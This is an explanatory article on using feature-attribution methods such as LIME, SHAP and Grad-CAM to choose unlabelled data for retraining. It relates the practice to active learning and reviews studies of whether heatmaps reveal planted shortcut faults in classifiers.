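# Choosing Unlabelled Data for Retraining with Feature-Attribution Explanations

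## What are feature attributions, and how could they guide which data to label?

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. These parts, or features, can be words in a text, pixels in an image or columns in a table. Engineers mostly use the scores to check what a model relies on, but they can also use them to decide what data to collect next. When the scores reveal unwanted behaviour, the engineers look for more examples of the same sort, have people label them, and retrain the model.

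Nguyen and Ghose (2023), in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?*, illustrate this with two restaurant reviews. One reads "I love the food here!" The other mentions a one-star rating and adds "that's how much I like the food here". A sentiment classifier (a model that sorts text into positive and negative) might label both as positive, which is wrong for the second review because it is sarcastic. An explainer underlines the words that most influenced each decision. If those are "love" in one review and "like" in the other, the practitioner can reasonably guess that the model treats such words as praise regardless of context. Correcting one label would do little to fix this, so she looks for more sarcastic reviews to label.

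The full cycle runs like this:

1. The practitioner trains a classifier on a labelled dataset and deploys it.
2. People use it, and their use produces new text without labels. This is the *pool*.
3. From time to time she draws a sample from the pool and runs an explainer on the model's predictions for it.
4. Some of the explanations look wrong. She searches the pool for similar cases.
5. Annotators label what she found.
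6. She retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle starts again with the new model.

### Where the scores come from

LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, give *local* explanations, meaning they explain one prediction at a time rather than the whole model. In their general form, they don't need access to the model's internals. They alter the input, run the model again and record how the output changes.

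Take the two-word review "Not great" and an invented classifier that outputs the probability that a review is positive. With two words there are only four versions of the text:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" | Weight in LIME's fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not, great | 0.2 | 1 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For text, LIME represents the input as a list of ones and zeros, one per word, for present and absent. It removes words at random, runs the classifier on each altered copy, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. The weights in the table are invented too, but they fall off with distance as LIME's do. Weighted least squares on these four rows gives

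$$g = 0.80 - 0.52\,[\text{not}] - 0.02\,[\text{great}]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the word is there and 0 if it isn't. The two coefficients are the attributions. "Not" pulls hard towards negative and "great" does almost nothing. For the full review the formula gives 0.26, while the classifier gives 0.20. A linear formula can't reproduce the way the two words act together, and LIME tolerates the error.

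For longer texts, LIME also limits how many words get a score, so that a person can read the result. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels. A column of numbers has no obvious "absent" value, so *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) creates LIME's 200 altered copies per prediction by adding random noise.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players. Start with no words, add them one at a time, note how far the output moves at each step, and average over every possible order:

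- "Not" first: the output goes from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. Adding "great" takes it from 0.4 to 0.2, a change of −0.2.
- "Great" first: the output goes from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4. Adding "not" takes it from 0.9 to 0.2, a change of −0.7.

So "not" scores −0.4 on average and "great" scores +0.1. The starting point, 0.5, is the *base value*, the prediction to expect when none of the features are known. (Strictly, SHAP does not delete a hidden feature. It averages the model's output over the values that the feature might have taken. Deleting words stands in for that in this example.) Base value and scores add up to 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2, exactly the classifier's output, and this holds for every input:

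$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

where φ₀ is the base value, φᵢ is the score of feature i and M is the number of features. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have it along with two others: an absent feature scores zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

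Lundberg and Lee also show that a LIME-style regression with the right weights returns the Shapley values, a variant they call Kernel SHAP. In the example, those weights are infinite for the full text and the empty one, and equal for the two in between. The regression then gives −0.4 and +0.1. LIME and SHAP therefore give "great" different signs for the same classifier and the same four predictions, only because their weights differ. Any method that selects data by comparing attributions depends on this choice of weights.

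A twenty-word text has more than a million versions, so both methods use a sample of them. If the sample is too small, the scores are unstable. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) studied pathology reports up to 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). With LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies, the explanations for the same report changed from run to run. Repeatable results required about 50,000 copies, which raised the computing time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. At three minutes per report, one machine would need almost six years to process a pool of a million reports.

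Gradient methods take less computation, but they need access to the inside of the neural network. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one number in the input changed very slightly. The simplest method computes the gradient of a class's score with respect to every pixel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues point out in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that pixel-level maps from this family of methods look nearly identical for different classes. In a photo with a cat and a dog, for example, the map for "cat" also highlights the dog.

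Their own method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which turns the image into a stack of small grids, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, sums the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap (14 by 14 cells for the networks they describe) of the regions that support that class. It takes one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, typically about a tenth of the computation needed by methods that hide parts of the image and classify it again.

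### Choosing what to label

Labelling data is slow and expensive. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), annotating a speech recording sound by sound can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. *Active learning* is a family of methods for using that effort well. The most common form starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. In each round, the current model helps decide which pool examples annotators will label, and then the model is retrained with the new labels included. The *labelling budget* is the number of examples that annotators can label in one round, and the *query strategy* is the rule that picks them.

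The baseline is *random sampling*, which draws examples uniformly from the pool and needs no model or explanations. A query strategy has to beat it to justify the extra work. Researchers usually compare the two by plotting accuracy against the number of labels acquired. Settles does this for a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 new labels, accuracy is 0.730 with random sampling and 0.810 with *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain.

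There is more than one way to measure "least sure". *Margin sampling* takes the gap between the two likeliest classes and picks the example where it is smallest. *Entropy sampling* computes −Σ p log p over all the classes, a quantity that is largest when the probability is spread evenly, and picks the example where it is highest. With two classes both rules make the same choice. With three they can part ways, as in an example from modAL's *Uncertainty sampling*, a tutorial for the software library that Nguyen and Ghose used for their active-learning baselines. Call the classes negative, neutral and positive:

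| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Margin | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Review B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Margin sampling selects B for labelling because the probabilities of its top two classes are closer together. Entropy sampling selects A because the model spreads probability across all three classes for A, but gives one class little or no probability for B.

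Both rules use only the output probabilities, so they can overlook the sarcastic review. Suppose the classifier gives it a 97% chance of being positive. Its margin is wide and its entropy is low, so neither rule will pick it until nearly everything else in the pool has been picked. But a person who reads the review and sees "like" underlined next to a one-star rating can tell that something is wrong, however confident the prediction is.

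### A query strategy with a person inside it

Nguyen and Ghose argue that the practitioner in their example is already doing active learning. They informally define a query strategy as a mechanism that identifies the most useful examples given the current model and an unlabelled pool. The explainer takes the model as an input, and the practitioner reads its output, notices a problem and retrieves similar cases from the pool for annotators to label. Together, these steps select examples for labelling, as margin sampling does in an ordinary active learning loop. Nguyen and Ghose found no earlier description of the practice as active learning.

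The relabelling matters because it supplies a standard of comparison. A team that explains, retrieves, labels 500 reviews and ends up with a better classifier may well credit the explanations. But 500 reviews drawn at random would probably have improved the classifier too. Once the workflow counts as a query strategy, the thing to measure is how much accuracy it buys with a given number of labels, compared with random sampling and the uncertainty rules at the same number. (Whether it comes out ahead is a matter for experiment.)

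The two are equivalent only in form. Computing entropy takes just the model and the pool, but noticing sarcasm takes knowledge that neither contains, in this case that compliments in one-star reviews are not sincere. That extra knowledge is the best reason to expect the workflow to find things that uncertainty sampling misses. Relying on it also makes the workflow awkward to test, since every trial needs a practitioner's time. Nguyen and Ghose replace the practitioner with a matrix formula so that they can simulate the whole loop.

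A person is also slow, so the workflow has two budgets. The explanation budget, which they put in the hundreds, is the number of predictions whose explanations someone can study in one round. The labelling budget is usually larger, from hundreds to thousands, and the pool may contain millions of examples. The practitioner therefore sees only a tiny fraction of the pool, chosen at random in their formulation, before she decides what to search for. If a fault affects one review in a thousand, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including an affected review, and she would still have to recognise the fault.

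### Similar names, different problems

Several other lines of work combine explanations with the word "active", and searches for one tend to turn up the rest.

*Active feature acquisition* is about choosing which features to measure, as when a doctor decides which test to order next for a patient. *AFABench* (2025) distinguishes it from active learning, which typically starts with all the features and acquires labels. Feature acquisition has both features and labels during training, and acquires feature values when a new case comes in. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) also contrasts the two by when queries are made, which is while building the classifier in active learning and while using it in feature acquisition.

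Explanations can also guide active feature acquisition. *Active feature acquisition via explainability-driven ranking* (Guney, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) selects features by their importance to each individual case. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) picks the features that add the most explanatory value per unit of cost, to tell people what they could change to get a different decision. Both use explanations to choose what to find out about a case, not which cases to label.

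A second line of work instead uses active learning to compute the explanation. LIME's explanations are unstable partly because it alters the input at random, so these methods choose the altered copies more carefully. Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, choose copies that are close to the original input and about which their stand-in for the model is still uncertain. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, also prefer nearby copies, but choose those expected to most reduce the uncertainty in the attribution scores. Both methods use the classifier's own outputs as "labels", so they need no annotator, and they leave the classifier unchanged.

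*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) is the hardest case to distinguish from using attributions to choose data, because its system, CAIPI, uses LIME explanations within an active-learning loop. However, an ordinary query strategy chooses each example first. The annotator then sees the model's prediction and its explanation, and can correct either one.

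## How do practitioners use explanations to notice surprising model behaviour?

Practitioners often run an explainer because a model has made a prediction they didn't expect. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who build or study language-processing systems. Eight used SHAP and seven used LIME, and several wanted to debug a model by finding out why it had made a decision they didn't expect. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 users of explanation methods, most of them academics. In a recent project, 24 had used feature attribution, and 18 had wanted to debug or improve a model.

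A result is surprising when it doesn't match what the viewer expected. The mismatch can take several forms:

- *A wrong prediction with a telling cause.* Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, describe a medical image model that misclassified a melanoma after someone had laid the word "regular" over the photo. The part of the network with the highest attribution was one that responds to text.
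- *A right prediction for a bad reason.* Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation for one of them highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.
- *Different predictions for similar inputs.* CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, tends to predict a lower-status job when a woman replaces the man in a picture, for example "nurse" where the right answer is "doctor".
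- *The same prediction for dissimilar inputs.* The sincere and the sarcastic restaurant reviews are one example. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, produced a starker one. They pasted a small source tag, the kind that credits a photographer, onto a picture of a Ferrari, and an image classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

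A person can notice a revealing cause or a bad reason in a single explanation. To notice that a model treats two inputs inconsistently, she has to see both and think of comparing them. This is hard because 200 explanations make 19,900 possible pairs.

### Surprise depends on the viewer

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. One company was building models to read drivers' facial expressions from video. Heatmaps showed that its smile detector relied on the mouth, which the engineers thought was fine. Its cheek-raise detector, trained on the same images with different labels, also relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers considered this a fault because they had different expectations for that model.

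Two people can also disagree about the same model. When an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues found this reassuring because it showed that the network was not behaving unreasonably. Someone using the network to sort a guitar shop's stock would probably be less reassured, since both kinds of guitar have a fretboard.

Viewers also need to know enough about the subject to recognise a surprising explanation. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of an engineer reading explanations for a model's decisions on medical texts. Without medical training, the engineer may not understand the highlighted terms well enough to tell a sensible reason from a strange one, and may ignore the explanations.

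Sometimes the surprise comes from the explainer rather than the model. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study, which explains credit-risk models for lenders, found that LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition, so it used Shapley values instead. That may have been the right decision, since LIME's scores can vary a lot between runs. But a team that picks an explainer because its output looks sensible may also filter out surprises it needs to see. It is hard to check whether the model or the explainer is at fault. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 34 people said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

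### Choosing which predictions to explain

A pool has too many explanations for anyone to read them all, so someone has to choose which ones to read. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls this choice crucial to successful debugging and points out that earlier evaluations mostly ignored how fast users can find a bug.

The simplest choice is a random sample, which works well for finding common faults but often misses rare ones. In the photo collection that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag, so a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged picture.

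Another option is to explain only the model's errors. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) cites two studies that did this using a labelled validation set. This is an efficient place to start because every prediction examined is known to be wrong. However, identifying errors requires labels, which the pool lacks. Examining only errors also reveals little about correct predictions made for bad reasons. For example, relying on "Posting" mostly gave the newsgroup classifier correct answers on its own test data.

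Ribeiro and colleagues designed a third method, *submodular pick*, which fills the explanation budget with explanations that overlap as little as possible. For text it works like this:

1. Run LIME on every candidate text. Put the results in a table W with one row per text and one column per word. Each entry is the size of that word's score, ignoring its sign.
2. Give each word j an importance, which is higher for words that matter in many explanations:

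$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

3. Define the coverage of a set of texts as the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations.
4. Pick the text with the highest coverage. Then keep adding whichever text increases the coverage most, until the budget runs out.

Finding the very best set is computationally intractable in general, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Take four invented reviews in which every highlighted word has a score of 1:

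| | great | slow | like | Coverage on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Review B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Review C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Review D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Importance of word | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.00 | |

With a budget of two, the method picks A (tied with B) and then D, because B and C would add nothing new. If D is the sarcastic review, the practitioner will see it, whereas two reviews drawn at random would include it only half the time.

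The same calculation makes rare faults harder to find in a large pool. A word that scores 1 in 900 explanations has an importance of 30, while one that scores 1 in a single explanation has an importance of 1, so common words use up the budget first. The method also avoids repetition, which can hide a fault where the model treats dissimilar inputs alike. Once a sincere review has covered "like", a sarcastic review with only "like" highlighted adds no coverage, so the practitioner won't see the two side by side.

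Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick by asking crowd workers which of two newsgroup classifiers would do better in the real world. The classifier described above scored 94.0% on its original test set but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the same subjects. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading features from the data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Each condition had 100 workers, and each worker saw explanations for a handful of documents. Workers chose the better classifier more often when submodular pick had selected the documents than when they were selected at random. But words like "Posting" are common in this dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well submodular pick would find a rare fault.

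### Clustering heatmaps

Ribeiro and colleagues left images for future work, because a patch in one photo has no obvious counterpart in another. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare whole heatmaps instead. They compute them with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an attribution method that starts from the model's output score and divides it up backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed, until every pixel has a share. Their clustering method, *spectral relevance analysis*, then has these steps:

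1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photos.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same shape and size.
3. Run spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps into a network and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces along the way. A large jump from one to the next indicates that the groups are well separated.
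5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common and whether it is a valid reason for the prediction.

For one classifier, the horse photos fell into four groups according to the relevant region: the horse and its rider, hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, source tags in portrait photos, and source tags in landscape photos. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photo, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker. The cut hardly affected a neural network that they fine-tuned on the same dataset, although both models had high test accuracy.

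The tag isn't very strong evidence that clustering is useful, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found it by looking at individual heatmaps. Their neural network provides a better example. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of the others. Clustering revealed that the network was recognising some aeroplanes by this padding, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane photos. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

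The tag produced two groups, which suggests that the clustering is sensitive to where the relevant pixels are. A fault that appears in a different place in every image might therefore not form a group. A person also still has to interpret the groups. The driver-video company in Bhatt and colleagues' study had 100 million frames and found that averaging heatmaps across videos was meaningless. It discussed clustering the heatmaps, but people would have had to label the clusters manually.

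### The husky-or-wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues also produced the best-known demonstration that explanations help people notice a fault. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, all correct except those for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

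| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The fault was also easy to find. Nearly half the students suspected the snow before they had seen any explanation, helped by two photos that broke the pattern. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) point out that picking such photos by hand would be laborious to repeat for other tasks. It also requires the researcher to know the fault, which a practitioner with a deployed model doesn't. This is why controlled tests such as *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) compare several kinds of fault.

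### Watching practitioners at work

Labarta and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers two problems with CLIP: text laid over an image, and gender bias in predicted jobs. The attributions were for internal components of the network, with descriptions such as "woman", rather than for pixels. At first the participants had only these attributions. Later they could also turn a component up or down and rerun the prediction.

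Seven of the eight participants recognised the text problem, and all eight recognised the gender bias. While they had only attributions, all of them reasoned from correlation, assuming that a component with a high score was probably to blame. One trusted the explanations because they were "very consistent with what I saw". Once they could intervene, all eight tested whether a component changed the prediction, and all eight corrected both problems. One participant fixed the text problem by trial and error without having recognised it. These success rates probably don't carry over to subtler faults, because participants could see the true label on the screen and the cause in the picture.

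Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, interviewed practitioners about how they debug image classifiers. Practitioners typically look at one heatmap, form a hypothesis and check it on more images. In the study's bird example, a heatmap might show that the model recognised a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it was standing on. The practitioner would then look at other woodpeckers, and at other birds on cactuses, to find out whether this was a one-off. Some interviewees wanted summary statistics, such as the share of woodpecker predictions that relied on a cactus, because checking image by image was slow.

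Balayn and colleagues then built a tool that offers several kinds of visual and textual explanation, and watched 18 practitioners use it. Two-thirds of them identified bugs. Others misread the explanations and found the wrong bug, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias. Someone who already suspects a particular bug can easily find a few heatmaps that seem to confirm it.

People did worse with tabular data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use SHAP and a type of model that is interpretable by design, on data with planted problems. For example, in an income dataset, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which recreated this problem, only 4 of the 11 users mentioned the missing ages, and 3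 mentioned a second problem, redundant columns. An algorithm trained on the SHAP scores could detect the missing ages, but it needed many data points to do so. A person who reads explanations one at a time is unlikely to notice the problem, because a single high earner aged 38 is unremarkable and only the number of them is strange.

Practitioners' opinions of explanation methods are mixed. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 26 of 34 respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but in Dhaini and colleagues' interviews, 11 of 15 said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals. These results are compatible, since a method can help without being enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and cite Kaur and colleagues' finding that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they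 misunderstand.

In the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied, engineers mostly used attributions as a sanity check, comparing them with their own intuition or that of domain experts. At one lender, for example, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch to check that the model used the same features a human would. The study also drew on interviews with about 20 data scientists who had not yet adopted explainers. They wanted to know where their models performed poorly and why, and what further data to gather.

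## Do attributions reveal the faults people look for?

If someone studies a deployed model's explanations and sees nothing odd, either the model is sound or the explanations fail to show what is wrong with it. She can't tell which, because nobody has a list of the model's faults. Researchers get around this by building faulty models on purpose. A *planted-fault test* goes like this:

1. Alter the training data so that a model will pick up a known fault. For example, paste a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of one class.
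2. Check that the model has really learned the fault.
3. Train a sound model on the unaltered data for comparison.
4. Compute attributions for both models. Show them to people, or compare them with a mask that marks where the fault is.
5. Count how often the attributions expose the faulty model and how often they wrongly accuse the sound one.

False alarms are easy to forget. An explainer that highlighted every tag would expose all the models that use tags, but it would also wrongly flag all the models that ignore them. The husky-or-wolf study didn't measure false alarms. The students never saw a sound classifier, so nobody knows whether the explanations would have made them distrust one too.

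### Four planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Julius Adebayo and three colleagues, covers four kinds of fault in image classifiers and more than a dozen attribution methods. The researchers compared heatmaps using the *structural similarity index*, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The researchers planted a shortcut by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the trained network still assigned 97% of them the label of the matching animal. The researchers then compared the network's heatmaps for the full pictures with its heatmaps for the backgrounds alone. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, so all the methods highlighted the background. But the only baseline was random noise, not heatmaps of the same pictures from a model that hadn't learned the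 shortcut. This part of the study therefore didn't test whether the methods also highlight the background when a model doesn't rely on it.

Attributions were much less useful for finding labelling errors. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. For each flipped image, they computed one heatmap from a model trained with the wrong label and another from a model trained with the right one. The two heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. This makes sense if the network relies on the animal in both cases, since a heatmap marks where the evidence is, not whether the label is right. Practitioners therefore probably won't find annotators' mistakes by reading heatmaps.

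For the third fault, the researchers reset the network's weights to random starting values, as a coding error might, one layer at a time starting nearest the output. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network, produced heatmaps that hardly changed when the upper layers were random. The same was true of several related methods, including one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Such heatmaps can't reveal much about what the upper layers have learned.

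Finally, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. Many of the heatmaps looked like those from a network trained on clothing. With plain gradients, for example, the heatmaps from the clothing and digit networks had a similarity of 0.70. But the two networks' pixel rankings had a correlation of only about 0.001, a difference that a person looking at the heatmaps would miss.

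The researchers also asked 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photos, predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. The heatmaps came from plain gradients, from *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and from *integrated gradients*, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. These were the median ratings for three of the five models:

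| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Shortcut model (one background per breed) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the random-label model, but mostly because it named the wrong breeds. The researchers had randomised all its training labels, so its mistakes were obvious. Participants rejected a model with a reset top layer and one applied to unfamiliar breeds for the same reason.

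The shortcut model is the more interesting case because its predictions on these photos were probably mostly right. The paper's conclusion that people failed to identify faulty models from attributions seems too harsh for gradients and SmoothGrad, where the median fell by two points and most participants said the heatmap didn't highlight what they had expected. With integrated gradients, though, the shortcut model's average rating (3.05) was slightly higher than the sound model's (2.81). The study also had no group without heatmaps, so some participants may simply have noticed the backgrounds in the photos.

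### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, designed their tests for viewers who don't know in advance what the fault is. They planted three shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos: a small text tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, which the model sorts by the patient's stage of development, they paired the tag with the class "pre-puberty".

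To check that a model had learned the tag, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many switched:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(\text{image with tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; f(\text{image without tag}) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model. A sound model had to score below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut. The researchers then compared each model's heatmaps with an ideal mask that covers only the shortcut. For the hand X-rays, the similarities were:

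| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, shortcut model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, sound model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, shortcut model | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the model ignored it. In the dog photos, plain gradients matched the tag better for the sound model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on it. Results for the stripes were similar.

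The blur was harder still, because no method matched it well even in the model that relied on it. A heatmap can show that the background matters, but not that its sharpness is the reason. Medical images pose the same problem. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) that a network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan even when a person sees no sign of it. Most attribution-based audits examine one image at a time and assume that the shortcut is visible.

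If the tag is rare, a practitioner may never see an image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the shortcut model's heatmaps with the sound model's on ordinary images. They conclude that the heatmaps give no warning of the tag. The similarities for guided backpropagation, 0.64 to 0.75, support this. For the other three methods, the similarities were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or nearly so by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. This difference is hard to interpret without the similarity between two *sound* models, which might differ just as much because of their random starting weights. In any case, a practitioner has only one model and so cannot make this comparison.

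Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the measure itself. In a simple test with drawn hearts and ovals, it gave almost the same value to ideal heatmaps (0.991) as to pure noise (0.996). They instead train a detector, a second classifier that tells from a heatmap whether the model behind it uses a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without, then used 140 of these to train the detector and the other 60 to test it. With integrated gradients on two datasets of simple shapes, the detector was right 72% to 100% of the time (guessing would give 50%). On one dataset it was almost always right even for images from unrelated classes with no shortcut in them, although a person could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

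So heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it there. But the detector learned from 70 models with the same fault it was looking for. Somebody had to know about the fault to build the detector, so it can't be used to find unexpected faults.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a larger user study, with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group about possible shortcuts and didn't warn the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and some saw only predictions. Others saw the results of TCAV, a method in which the user names a concept, such as "tag", collects examples of it, and measures how strongly it affects a class. These were the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

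| | Not warned: sound | Not warned: shortcut | Warned: sound | Warned: shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. A fourth group, who saw the most influential training images, gave a median of 3 in every condition. The researchers count SmoothGrad as a failure, which is right if the aim is to stop a bad model from being used, but choosing data is a less demanding task. Without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the shortcut model's median from 4 to 3, and a practitioner who feels unsure may well look at more examples. The study didn't measure whether participants were unsure for the right reason.

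A more recent planted-fault test went better. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for sounds that recur across many explanations, so nobody has to judge recordings one at a time. The researchers planted five shortcuts, and the models learned four. The pipeline clearly identified three of those four but described the other, wind, too vaguely as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without shortcuts. The test was small, but it suggests that part of the problem is how people read explanations.

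### Do heatmaps just highlight whatever stands out?

Something must make a sound model's heatmap light up a tag that the model ignores. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the idea that bright or sharp-edged things get high scores whatever the model has learned. They took 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset:

- *Confounded:* 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark, so it is a useful clue.
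- *Balanced:* half the dogs and half the cats have it, so it says nothing about the class.
- *No watermark:* none of the photos have it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version. The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Given random images of a dog and a cat, these networks ranked the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time on similarly confounded data, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

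For new photos with and without the watermark, the researchers then divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all five attribution methods and all three kinds of training data. It was highest for networks trained on photos without watermarks. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training (confounded as opposed to balanced data) explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar maps.

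Another experiment reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, now gave the watermark *less* importance than the same area without it. These methods seem to respond largely to the size of the numbers in the input.

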